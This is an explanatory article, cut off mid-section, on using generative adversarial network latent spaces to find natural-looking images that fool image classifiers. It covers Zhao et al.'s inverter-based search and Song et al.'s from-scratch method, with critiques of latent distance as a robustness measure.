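# Searching GAN Latent Spaces for Natural-Looking Adversarial Images

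## What does it mean to search a GAN for adversarial images?

Searching the latent space of a generative adversarial network (GAN) is a way to find images that look ordinary to people but that an image classifier gets wrong. A GAN turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image, and changing the numbers changes the image. Someone can try many codes, submit each resulting image to a classifier, and keep the images that the classifier labels differently from how a person would. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017) starts with a real image and uses an extra network, an inverter, to find the code around which to search. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) starts with a random code and a chosen class.

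Both groups were reacting to earlier work on adversarial examples. These are inputs, found by deliberate search, that people label correctly but a classifier gets wrong.

### Classifiers and small perturbations

An image classifier is a function $f: \mathbb{R}^n \to \{1, \dots, k\}$ that takes n pixel values and returns the number of one of k classes (notation from *Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 survey by Serban, Poll and Visser). For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in many of the early experiments, n is 784 (28 by 28 pixels) and k is 10. Training adjusts the function's parameters until it mislabels few images in a labelled training set. Researchers then use a separate test set to measure how often it labels new images correctly.

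A network with a high test score can still mislabel images that are nearly identical to the test images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely perceptible changes to images, chosen to maximise a network's prediction error, and the network then mislabelled them. The same changes could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

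Researchers measure the size of a change to an image with a norm and limit it to some value ε. Three norms are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L0 "norm" is the number of altered pixels. If MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.1 lets an attacker change all 784 pixels, each by up to a tenth of the full range. A changed image that stays within the limit and fools the classifier is called a perturbation-based adversarial example.

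Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap recipe for making them, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here J is the loss that training minimises, θ the classifier's parameters, x the image and y its correct label. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and the method moves every pixel by exactly ε in that direction. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a simple softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered test images. A stronger network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

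Limiting the size of the change also means that nobody has to check the altered image to label it. If the original is a 7 and no pixel has changed much, the altered image is presumably still a 7. Any method that drops the limit needs another way to get the label.

Zhao and colleagues criticized these examples for two reasons. A deployed classifier is unlikely ever to meet worst-case noise, so its failure on noise is a poor guide to its failures in use. The noise also has no meaning, so a person who looks at the speckle that made the classifier read a digit as a "2" learns nothing about which features of handwriting the classifier relies on. In one of their own examples, slightly thickening the bottom stroke of a digit and thinning the stroke above it produces the same wrong label, and a person can describe that change.

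The noise is still somewhat informative, though. When Goodfellow and colleagues added such images to the training of one MNIST network, its error on ordinary test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and Zhao and colleagues accept that training on them can help. Their complaint is better read as the narrower one that noise shows that the classifier has weak points without showing which differences between plausible pictures matter to it.

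A separate objection concerns security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that research on defences against small perturbations mostly studied toy games, because real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past an automatic copyright detector, and viewers will tolerate the result. Song and colleagues make a similar point, that an attacker could replace a stop sign with a newly made one, in another font or a smaller size, that drivers still recognise but a classifier does not. It isn't obvious that anyone would bother, since covering or removing the sign is easier, as Serban and colleagues remark of earlier stop-sign attacks. The search for natural-looking errors is easier to justify as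 a way of testing classifiers than as a forecast of what criminals will do.

Researchers still study small perturbations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, defines an adversarial example as a natural example with a small, well-crafted change.

### Generative adversarial networks

Almost every point in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST pixels is static. A search that moves freely through this space will therefore nearly always leave the region of real handwriting. Searching through the outputs of a generator is a way to stay near that region.

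Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator G maps a latent code z, a random vector, to an image. The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve. Formally, training seeks

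$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where x is a real image. In theory the game ends when the generator's images follow the same distribution as the real ones and D outputs ½ everywhere.

When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one code to another, the generated digits changed shape gradually, for instance from a 7 into a 1. Neighbouring codes therefore tend to give similar images, so it makes sense to search near a code, but moving far enough crosses into another class. Goodfellow and colleagues also warned that a badly balanced generator can collapse, sending many different codes to the same image, which leaves little to search.

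Original GANs were hard to train, and both founding groups used a later version, the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty. The Wasserstein or earth-mover distance treats the real images and the generated ones as two heaps of earth and asks for the least cost of reshaping one heap into the other, where cost is the mass moved times the distance. A network that researchers call a critic estimates it. The critic outputs a score instead of a probability, since its job is no longer to sort real from fake, and the theory requires that this score never change faster than the image does. The first Wasserstein GAN enforced that rule by clipping the critic's weights to a narrow range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipping pushed critics towards overly simple functions, and replaced it with a penalty. Their critic minimises

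$$\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

with λ set to 10 and x̂ a random point on the straight line between a real image and a generated one. The last term pulls the slope of the score towards 1 at those points.

Gulrajani and colleagues' method was much more reliable than the standard GAN. They trained 200 randomly chosen network designs with each method on small ImageNet pictures and counted a run as successful if its Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality, exceeded 5. Their method alone succeeded on 147 designs, the standard GAN alone on none, both on 42, and neither on 11.

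In both founding methods, the latent code follows a normal distribution, so each of its numbers is usually close to zero. Zhao and colleagues used codes of 64 numbers for MNIST and 128 for photographs of churches and towers. The generator was trained only on codes that are likely under this distribution, so a search that moves far from them may not produce sensible images.

A plain GAN offers no control over what the picture shows. Conditional GANs add a class label, which Mirza and Osindero fed to both networks (*Image Generation Models*, 2026). Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) introduced the AC-GAN in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*. Its generator receives a label along with the random code, and its discriminator has two outputs, one for real or generated and one for the class. Training pushes the discriminator to get both right, and the generator to produce images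 that pass as real and that the discriminator classifies correctly. The class output is the auxiliary classifier, which belongs to the attacker's own GAN and is a different network from the attacked classifier f. Song and colleagues combined the auxiliary classifier with a Wasserstein critic and the gradient penalty.

A GAN given the label "7" may not generate a 7. Odena and colleagues trained GANs on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and ran the generated images through a separate, pretrained classifier. It assigned the intended class to 10.1% of them, compared with 81% of real training images at the same resolution. Some of that gap may come from the classifier's weakness on odd-looking images, and ten digits are far easier to generate than a thousand kinds of object. Still, the result shows why someone has to check what a generated image depicts.

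### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the classifier completely, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients, as the fast gradient sign method requires. With a GAN, the attacker computes gradients back through the classifier and then the generator to find how to change the latent code instead of the pixels. Song and colleagues use this approach.

An attacker with black-box access can only submit images to the classifier and see its outputs. Zhao and colleagues sample latent codes, generate images from them, query the classifier with each image, and keep the ones it misclassifies. This is slower than following gradients, but it works on any classifier, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and have no gradients. Gilmer and colleagues note that a realistic black-box setting might also limit the number of queries.

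They also separate targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong label. "Black-box" here refers only to the attacker's access to the classifier. The attacker still needs enough suitable images to train a GAN. Song and colleagues trained theirs on every available image in each dataset, including test images, assuming that attackers can obtain many.

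### Two definitions

Song and colleagues made the break with small perturbations exact. Let O be the set of legitimate images, meaning all those that look realistic to people. Let o be an oracle that gives the correct label for any image in O; in practice the oracle is human judgement. Let T be a set of test images inside O. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in O \mid \exists x' \in T: \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \,\wedge\, f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

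and the unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in O \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

The first line describes an image x that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within ε of some test image x′, where the classifier labels x′ correctly and people give both images the same label. The second requires only that x be legitimate and that the classifier get it wrong. Every member of the first set therefore belongs to the second, but not every member of the second belongs to the first. For example, a newly drawn 7 that the classifier labels 2 is in the second, unrestricted set, but it will seldom fall within a small ε of any test image, because two people's 7s usually differ by nearly the full range at some pixel. A proof that no perturbation below ε can fool a classifier therefore doesn't rule out most of the unrestricted set.

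The larger, unrestricted set contains every ordinary mistake on a legitimate picture, including test images that the classifier gets wrong with no attacker involved. Gilmer and colleagues define adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, and in latent-space work the deliberate search supplies that intent. The oracle gives no answer outside O, so a patch of static that a classifier confidently labels "5" is not in the unrestricted set.

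If the generator g were perfect, every legitimate image would be g(z, y) for some code z and class y, and the search would mean finding pairs (z, y) where f(g(z, y)) differs from y. Real generators miss many legitimate images and produce some that are illegitimate or show the wrong class.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, also trained a GAN against a classifier, but the generator in their system, AdvGAN, takes an existing image and outputs a small perturbation to add to it. AdvGAN therefore produces perturbation-based adversarial images and does not search latent codes for whole images.

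### Three demands on a natural adversarial image

Words like "natural" and "legitimate" combine three requirements, and an image can meet some without meeting the others. The classifier must give the image a different label from the class it is meant to show. People must still see the intended class. The image must also look like a real example of its kind, which for digits means something a person might have written.

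Suppose the intended class is 7.

- The image is a clear 7 with grey speckle all over the background, and the classifier outputs 3. Everyone reads a 7, so error and class hold, but nobody would take it for pen on paper.
- The generator, given the label 7, produces a neat 1, and the classifier outputs 1. The picture looks real and the output differs from the intended class. People read a 1 as well, however, so the classifier was right and the generator wrong. A program that only compares the output with the requested label would record a successful attack.
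- The image is a tidy 7 with a bar through the stem, and the classifier outputs 7. Class and realism hold, and there is no error to report.

A 7 with a long, slanted stem and a slightly heavy foot meets all three demands if people accept it as handwriting and read it as a 7 while the classifier outputs 2. Only people can reliably judge class and realism, and they need a separate question for each. They should be asked which digit the image shows to check its label, and whether it looks handwritten to check its realism.

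Attackers don't always need all three either. In the taxonomy of Gilmer and colleagues, a "non-suspicious" input has to look real to a human but can show anything, while a "content-constrained" input has to show specific content, such as a cat, but can look strange.

In September 2018, Brown, Carlini and colleagues announced a contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* in which an adversarial image must fool a model and clearly belong to a class, but need not look realistic. Defenders submit a model that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers get the model's code and parameters and may send any image, with no norm limit. They win if every human judge agrees that the image is unambiguously one of the two and the model confidently gives the other label. Defenders are not penalized for abstaining on attack images, but their model must correctly label at least 80% of a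 private set of clean pictures. The first defence to survive 90 days would take half the prize pool.

The announcement opened only a warm-up round against three fixed attacks, none of which searches a GAN. Two alter pixels, and one uses spatial transformations such as rotation. The full contest was to follow once defenders could reliably beat these attacks.

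## How does the search work when it starts from a real image?

Zhao and colleagues start with a real image that a classifier labels correctly, such as a scan of a handwritten 5. They search the latent codes of a GAN trained on digits for one that produces another 5, which a person might just as easily have written but which the classifier labels differently. A GAN only maps codes to images, so the method first needs a network that supplies a code for the scan.

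### Finding a code for a real image

For MNIST, Zhao and colleagues first trained a Wasserstein GAN on the 60,000 training images, without using their labels. They then kept the generator G fixed and trained the inverter I, which takes an image and outputs a code of 64 numbers. The inverter consists of two fully connected layers on top of the critic's last hidden layer, so it uses features the critic learned for telling real digits from generated ones.

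Training adjusts the inverter's parameters γ to reach

$$\min_\gamma \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|G(I_\gamma(x)) - x\| \; + \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathcal{L}(z, I_\gamma(G(z)))\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the distance between a real image x and the image generated from the inverter's code for x. The second term starts from a random code z, generates an image, uses the inverter to map that image back to a code, and measures the divergence $\mathcal{L}$ between that code and z. For images, $\mathcal{L}$ is the L2 distance and λ is 1.

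Each term makes up for a weakness in the other. With the reconstruction error alone, the inverter could map a digit to a code far outside the region the generator trained on, as long as the generator could redraw the digit well from there. A search starting from such a code would mostly find nonsense images. The second term uses only codes drawn from the normal distribution, so it pulls the inverter's outputs back towards that region. But it also uses only generated images, so an inverter trained on it alone could do badly on real scans.

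*Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why no inverter can be exact. Different codes can produce the same image, so an image may have no single correct code. The generator also cannot produce every real image, so some images have no code at all. An inverter trained only on pixel differences has to compromise on images it cannot match, so the rebuilt images are blurred.

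A small pixel difference isn't a reliable sign of a good inversion either. Lin and colleagues compared ways of rebuilding images from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Adjusting the code by gradient descent for 200 steps gave the smallest pixel error, 0.03, but a pretrained classifier recognised only 44% of the rebuilt images. Their own inverter had a pixel error of 0.10, and the classifier recognised 59% of its images. Digits are much easier to rebuild than photographs, so rebuilding probably loses less on MNIST. But Zhao and colleagues found that adjusting the inverter's code further, with the GAN fixed, improved their adversarial images.

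The search begins at the code z′ = I(x), which produces the image G(z′), an inexact redrawing of x. If the classifier already labels the redrawn digit differently from the original, the search will succeed almost at once, at a distance close to zero, because the inverter's error has changed the label.

### The nearest code that changes the answer

Zhao and colleagues define the natural adversarial example x* for an image x as

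$$x^* = G(z^*), \quad z^* = \underset{\tilde{z}}{\text{argmin}} \; \|\tilde{z} - I(x)\| \;\; \text{such that} \;\; f(G(\tilde{z})) \neq f(x)$$

The search starts from z′, the code of x, and looks for z*, the nearest code whose image the classifier labels differently from x. The distance between the two codes, Δz = ‖z* − z′‖, is the latent distance. Unlike a perturbation-based attack, the search sets no limit on the size of the change.

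The paper illustrates the idea with points that lie along a curve in a plane and a classifier whose boundary is a horizontal line. The nearest point across the line is directly above the starting point, where no data fall. A search along the curve goes further and crosses the line to the left, at a point that could occur in real data.

The definition does not use the correct label of x, so the search can run on unlabelled images.

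### Searching outwards

Finding z* exactly would mean checking every code, so Zhao and colleagues sample codes instead. Their first algorithm, iterative stochastic search, samples in thin shells around z′, moving outwards. With their settings for images, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Record the classifier's label for x, compute z′ with the inverter, and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw 5,000 random vectors with lengths between r and r + 0.01, add each one to z′, and generate an image from each sum.
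3. Query the classifier with all 5,000 images.
4. If every label matches the recorded one, increase r by 0.01 and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, keep the images whose labels differ and return the one with the code nearest to z′.

The search returns the nearest label change among its samples, but a nearer one may well exist, because 5,000 samples cover few of the directions in a 64-dimensional shell. A simplified case shows roughly how much the search overshoots. If the label changes at a flat boundary whose nearest point is a distance D from z′, a vector of length r crosses the boundary only if its component toward that point is more than a fraction D/r of its length. In 64 dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so this fraction is typically 1/8, and the largest among 5,000 random vectors is usually around 0.44. The search therefore finds nothing until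 r is well beyond D. Because each shell has new samples, it stops on average at about twice the true distance. Ten times as many samples per shell would reduce this only to about 1.9 times.

Real boundaries aren't flat, and a small pocket of errors in one direction would be even harder to hit, so reported latent distances are best read as loose upper estimates. They may still rank classifiers correctly if the search overestimates the distance by a similar factor for each.

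### Searching inwards

The outward search uses most of its computation on shells close to z′ where no label changes. The second algorithm, hybrid shrinking search, starts from a wide range and narrows it.

The person running the search chooses an upper limit on distance, say 4, and the algorithm samples codes at distances from 0 to 4. If the nearest code that changes the label is at 2.4, the limit drops to 2.4 and the next batch covers distances from 0 to 2.4. If that batch contains a label change at 1.9, the limit drops to 1.9. If the next batch contains none, the limit stays at 1.9 and the lower end rises to the midpoint, 0.95, so that the same number of samples covers only the outer half of the range. A label change at 1.7 would then lower the limit to 1.7 and reset the lower end to 0. This phase stops when the two ends are less than 0.01 apart.

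In the second phase, the algorithm samples codes from a shell 0.01 thick just inside the current limit. If any of them change the label, the distance to the nearest of these becomes the new limit. If none do, the algorithm moves one shell further in. It stops after a preset number of shells in a row without a label change and returns the nearest label-changing code it has found.

Halving the range reduces the number of batches needed. With the limit at 1.6, eight empty batches in a row shrink the range below 0.01, whereas the outward search needs 160 batches to cover the same distance. However, the first phase skips the inner half of the range after a single empty batch, even though that batch may have missed a label change there. Zhao and colleagues report that the hybrid search ran about four times faster and gave similar results.

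### What a search costs

The average latent distance for LeNet, a convolutional network and one of the MNIST classifiers tested, was 1.61. An outward search to that distance covers 161 shells at 5,000 queries each, or 805,000 queries for one adversarial digit. If the fourfold speed-up reflects a fourfold saving in queries, the hybrid search needs about 200,000.

The number of queries is no obstacle for a small digit classifier on one's own computer, because each query takes a tiny fraction of a second and the images can be processed in batches. Zhao and colleagues still say that the outward search takes a lot of computation. Against someone else's system, the search would take too long to be practical. At one query per second, 805,000 queries take more than nine days, and even the faster search takes more than two days. So although the method is black-box, an outsider could not use it against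 a commercial service without being noticed.

The method requires training the GAN and the inverter first, but both can then be reused against any number of classifiers for the same kind of image.

### Is the search guaranteed to find an adversary?

Zhao and colleagues write that both algorithms are "guaranteed to find an adversary", meaning one whose distance is an upper bound on the smallest possible distance. The bound holds for any code the search returns, since the nearest label change cannot be further away than one already found, but it does not guarantee that the search will return a code.

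The outward search stops only when it finds an image whose label differs from the original's. If a classifier output 7 for every image, the search would run forever. With a reasonable digit classifier the search will end, because the generator can draw all ten digits. If the search starts from a 5, codes far enough away produce 3s and 8s, and the search stops when the classifier labels one of them correctly. The label has then changed because the digit changed, so the search has not found a classifier mistake.

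The hybrid search returns no latent code if no sample within the starting limit changes the label. In that case, the lower end of the search range rises towards the limit until the first phase stops, and the second phase checks a few shells just inside the limit before the algorithm ends. The user therefore has to choose a starting limit large enough to include a label change.

So for an ordinary classifier and a generous limit, the search will almost certainly find some image that the classifier labels differently. That image is an adversarial example, as the previous section defined it, only if people still see the original class in it and the classifier is therefore wrong.

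### Results on handwritten digits

Zhao and colleagues compared a random forest with five trees, which labelled 90.45% of the test digits correctly, with LeNet, which labelled 98.71% correctly. Some of the changes the search found were easy to describe. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of one 5 was enough to make LeNet output 3.

They then ran the hybrid search on 100 test images, ten of each digit, against both classifiers. The average latent distance was 1.24 for the random forest and 1.61 for LeNet. LeNet's adversarial digit was the more distant of the two for 78 images, a split that would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 tries. The random forest's was more distant for the other 22, so a single image is weak evidence of which classifier is better, and any comparison has to use an average.

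A latent distance of 1.61 is about a fifth of the length of a typical code and a seventh of the typical distance between two random codes. Each of the 64 numbers in a code has a standard deviation of 1, so a typical code has a length of √64 = 8, and two random codes are typically √128 ≈ 11.3 apart. If the change is spread evenly, each number moves by about 0.2 standard deviations.

A random vector of length 1.61 is nearly perpendicular to a code of length 8, so adding it gives a new code of length about 8.2. Although nothing in the algorithm keeps the search in the region the generator was trained on, it stays there on average, which matters for realism.

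Zhao and colleagues also tested a wider set of MNIST classifiers, starting with networks that had a single hidden layer of 2 to 1,024 neurons. As the width grew, the average latent distance rose in much the same way as test accuracy, and the adversarial versions of one test image of a 3 looked less and less like the original. They saw a similar pattern when they kept the design fixed and lowered the dropout rate, the share of neurons randomly switched off at each training step, from 90% to zero. Across 80 classifiers that differed in layer sizes, regularisation and amount of training data, they described the correlation between accuracy and average latent distance as strong. They also ran the same search on English sentences, against classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another and against Google Translate.

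### Does latent distance measure robustness?

Zhao and colleagues concluded from these results that latent distance can evaluate a classifier without labelled data. For example, a hospital choosing between two image classifiers could compare them on its own unlabelled scans by measuring how far the search has to go before each one changes its prediction.

Zhao and colleagues treat a larger distance as greater robustness, but they have no separate measure of robustness to check it against. They compare it with test accuracy instead. Across the 80 classifiers, average latent distance goes up with accuracy for MNIST and the kinds of network they tried. The distance may be useful as a label-free estimate of accuracy, but it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of how well a classifier withstands an attack.

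Part of the correlation could also come from how the search defines an adversarial example. It compares each new label with f(x), the classifier's own label for the original image, even if that label is wrong. Among 100 randomly chosen test digits, a classifier with 90.45% accuracy will mislabel about nine or ten, and LeNet about one. If a classifier misreads a 7, the nearest label change may be to 7, and the search will then record a correct answer as an adversarial example. Misread images probably also lie close to a class boundary, which would shorten the average distance for the less accurate classifier. Such a correlation would appear even if the two classifiers were equally stable on the digits they read correctly.

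A larger latent distance isn't always better. A classifier that outputs 7 for every image has an unlimited latent distance and an accuracy of about 10%. Less extreme classifiers can keep outputting 5 after the digit has plainly turned into a 3. Their latent distance would be larger than that of a perfect classifier, which changes its label exactly where people would. None of the networks Zhao and colleagues tried seems to have had this fault, but the measure doesn't penalise it.

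#### The generator sets the ruler

Latent distance also depends on how a particular generator maps codes to images. GAN training constrains which images the generator produces and how often, but it does not directly constrain how far apart the codes of two given images are.

Distances between codes can change even when a generator's images and their probabilities stay the same. Suppose that, before a code enters a trained generator, its first two numbers are treated as a point in a plane and rotated around the origin by an angle proportional to the point's distance from the origin. This moves points along circles and preserves areas, so a normally distributed code stays normally distributed. The modified generator therefore makes the same images with the same probabilities, and no critic could tell it from the original. But if the angle is 2 radians per unit of distance, two points on the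 same ray at distances 1 and 1.5 from the origin go from 0.5 apart to almost 1.3 apart.

Real networks tend towards smooth arrangements, so a strong twist is unlikely in practice. But the construction shows why the numbers can't be interpreted on their own. A 1.61 from Zhao and colleagues' GAN and a 1.61 from someone else's are not the same amount of change. When they compare two classifiers, they use the same generator and inverter for both, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a different generator, with its codes arranged differently, might in principle rank two closely matched classifiers the other way round.

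#### Later tests

Several groups have since examined how accuracy and latent-space errors relate, and their results support part of the claim.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, controlled accuracy directly by training one network design on between 250 and 40,000 images, five times at each size. They then attacked the networks through the latent space, using gradients to change each number in the code by at most 0.3. They tested on handwritten characters, pictures of clothing, and letters rendered in a thousand fonts, for which they knew the true process that produces the images. As test error fell, a smaller share of the attacks succeeded. The link was clear for the fonts and handwriting but looser for clothing, where they think their generative model's images weren't close enough to the mistakes a classifier makes on real pictures.

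Stutz and colleagues' explanation is that a plausible image that fools the classifier is a test error that someone went looking for, so a classifier with fewer errors has fewer to find. When they attacked the same networks with small pixel perturbations, the success rate hardly depended on test error, except for networks that had undergone adversarial training. If this carries over to Zhao and colleagues' classifiers, latent distance indicates how accurate a classifier is but gives almost no information about its resistance to small pixel perturbations.

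*Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) comes closest to a direct replication. In the revised version, the researchers trained fifteen classifiers for each of three tasks: reading MNIST digits, telling men from women in photographs of faces, and telling bedrooms from churches. For each task, they trained three classifiers in each of five ways: a single pass through the data, ordinary training, training with altered copies of the images, training on images with visible noise, and the last two combined. They used gradients to estimate the smallest change to the latent code that made each classifier mislabel the image.

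For faces, the results match Zhao and colleagues' claim. The five groups' average latent distances follow the same order as their accuracies, which range from 94.3% to 97.6%. The match is weaker for bedrooms and churches. In one of two settings, the group trained on noisy images had the lowest accuracy of the five, 92.8%, but the largest latent distance. On MNIST, all five groups were between 98.0% and 99.1% accurate. The least accurate group had the shortest distance, but the most accurate did not have the longest. The measure is still of some use because it ranks clearly different classifiers correctly, but it is unreliable for closely matched ones, which are usually what someone choosing between two good products has to compare.

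The same researchers also measured robustness to small pixel changes. Training on noisy images improved it greatly, by a factor of about four for faces, but did not consistently improve robustness in the latent space. The researchers call their results on the link between the two kinds of robustness inconclusive. Adversarial images for the noise-trained classifiers differed more from the originals in pixels, although the latent distances were similar, so equal steps in the latent space can evidently change an image by different amounts.

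A newer method, *GREAT Score* (2023), uses images from a generative model to estimate a classifier's average resistance to pixel perturbations. Its rankings correlate highly with those of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by attacking them. GREAT Score doesn't measure latent distance, so it isn't evidence for Zhao and colleagues' number. Its tests with different GANs are still relevant, because the scores changed with the quality of the GAN, as any evaluation that uses a generator partly measures the generator.

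### What people saw in the images

Zhao and colleagues ran a small pilot study to test whether the adversarial digits looked natural. They picked 20 test images, two of each digit, made one adversarial version of each against the random forest and one against LeNet, and collected 13 responses to each question. No fraction of 13 rounds to the shares they report, so the figures presumably pool 13 answers for each of the 20 images.

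| | Random forest | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Looks handwritten | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Judged closer to the original | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The second row is the better evidence for latent distance. People's judgments of which of the two images had changed more mostly matched the measure, so it seems to track visible change, at least for two classifiers this different. The first row is less favorable to the method, because people said in nearly three in ten answers that LeNet's adversarial digits did not look handwritten. LeNet requires larger changes, and larger changes gave worse images. The method therefore produces its least natural images for the better classifiers, whose remaining errors would be the most interesting to see.

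Participants also compared two sets of adversarial digits made against LeNet, one by the latent search and one by the fast gradient sign method. They found the changes from the latent search more natural in 78% of cases. The comparison somewhat favours the latent search because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the look of the fast gradient sign images depends heavily on the choice of ε. With a small enough ε, most people would see no change at all.

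Nobody asked the participants which digit each image showed. If the search had started from a 5 and produced a well-formed 3, they could have correctly judged the image to be handwritten. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 20 images in each set the classifier got wrong and how many had really become a different digit. In one of the church and tower photographs, the search turned a tree into a tower.

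In their discussion, Zhao and colleagues accept that the method relies on an unchecked assumption: a small enough change to the code keeps the digit in its class. They also accept that large changes can produce an image that seems to belong to another class. They reply that the fast gradient sign method relies on the same assumption, since a large ε also yields noisy images that may no longer show the original digit. They did see digits change class in some cases. They say the classifier in those cases had needed a much larger change than other classifiers did before its prediction changed, and that this is why the method can be used to evaluate classifiers.

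The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is only partly fair. With that method, the researcher can keep ε small and accept that some attacks fail, whereas the latent search continues until the classifier's label changes. The search has to go further against a better classifier, so it is more likely to end on an image that really belongs to another class. Against a perfect classifier, it would always end on such an image, which would still be counted as adversarial.

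Their last point holds for ranking classifiers, because a ranking depends only on how distant LeNet's images are, whether they are errors or new digits. But the point doesn't help someone who wants to know what a classifier gets wrong, which was the original reason for making the images natural.

The MNIST figures from the 2020 study give some indication of how much this might matter. Its researchers trained a separate generator for each digit, so the codes around a 5 produce more 5s. The smallest changes that made their classifiers err averaged about 2.4 to 3.0 on Zhao and colleagues' scale, compared with Zhao and colleagues' own 1.61, even though the 2020 study used gradient search, which usually finds smaller changes than Zhao and colleagues' random sampling. The shorter distance may partly reflect that Zhao and colleagues' generator draws all ten digits, so a small change can reach a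 neighbouring digit. It may equally reflect only that the two generators arrange their codes differently.

Stutz and colleagues also train a separate generator for each class. They count an image as adversarial only if the classifier gets it wrong and the original class is still the most probable one for the new image. In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so they rely on each generator to stay within its class. The search then can't easily turn a 5 into a 3, but a generator trained only on 4s could still produce a sloppy 4 that most people would read as a 9.

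## How does the search work when the image is made from scratch?

Song and colleagues use one generator for all the classes, which takes the class as an input along with the code. To make a 7 (the source class) that a classifier labels as a 2 (the target class), the attacker draws a random code and generates a 7 from it. The attacker then changes the code in steps, using the classifier's gradients to choose each one, until the classifier outputs 2. The class input stays at 7 throughout. Because the search starts from a generated image, it needs no inverter, so reconstruction error can't produce a false success.

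### Training the generator

The generator g(z, y) belongs to an AC-GAN, which also contains a critic d and an auxiliary classifier c. Write c(y | x) for the auxiliary classifier's confidence, between 0 and 1, that image x shows class y. Training adjusts the generator to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\left[d(g(z,y)) + \log c(y \mid g(z,y))\right]$$

The generator therefore improves when the critic's score rises and when the auxiliary classifier recognises the requested class. Song and colleagues print a minus sign before the logarithm, which would train the generator to avoid the requested class. Their generator mostly produces the requested class, so the mistake is presumably only in the printed formula.

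The critic and the auxiliary classifier train together, minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y}[d(g(z,y))] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[d(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\log c(y \mid x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} d(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

Without the term containing c, this is the Wasserstein critic's loss with its gradient penalty. The term containing c uses only real images and their correct labels, so the auxiliary classifier learns like any other classifier and can make ordinary mistakes.

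The network designs come mostly from Gulrajani and colleagues, whose label-conditioned GAN had an Inception score of 8.42 on CIFAR-10, behind only one other published model. Song and colleagues adapted that design for MNIST and for SVHN, a collection of 32-by-32 colour pictures of house numbers from Google Street View. They used a design for 64-by-64 photographs for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that they sorted into female and male.

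The attacked classifier is not used in this training, which *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) calls "blind to the target classifier". One generator can therefore be used to attack any number of classifiers for the same kind of picture.

### The three terms of the loss

The attacker looks for a code z that minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$$

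The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers that the attacker chooses.

The target-class term is

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}}))$$

where f(y | x) is the attacked classifier's confidence in class y. The term is 0 when the classifier is certain of the target class. It is 4.6 when the confidence is 1% and 13.8 when it is one in a million. The logarithm matters at the start of a search, when the classifier is almost sure of the source class. A rise in confidence from one in a million to one in a thousand would barely change the confidence itself, but it halves the term.

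The hinge term limits how far the code can move from its random start z⁰:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\; 0\right)$$

Here m is the number of coordinates in the code. A coordinate can move by up to ε without penalty, and beyond that the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. The bound ε limits movement in the latent space, not pixel changes. The limit is soft because a coordinate can go past it if doing so lowers the other terms by more than it raises the hinge term.

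Song and colleagues added the hinge mainly so that the search would produce varied images. They warn that without it, the search might always end at the same image for a given class, whatever random code it started from. The hinge should also help preserve the class, because a good generator produces an image of the source class from almost any random code, and a code close to the start should give a similar image.

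The auxiliary term is

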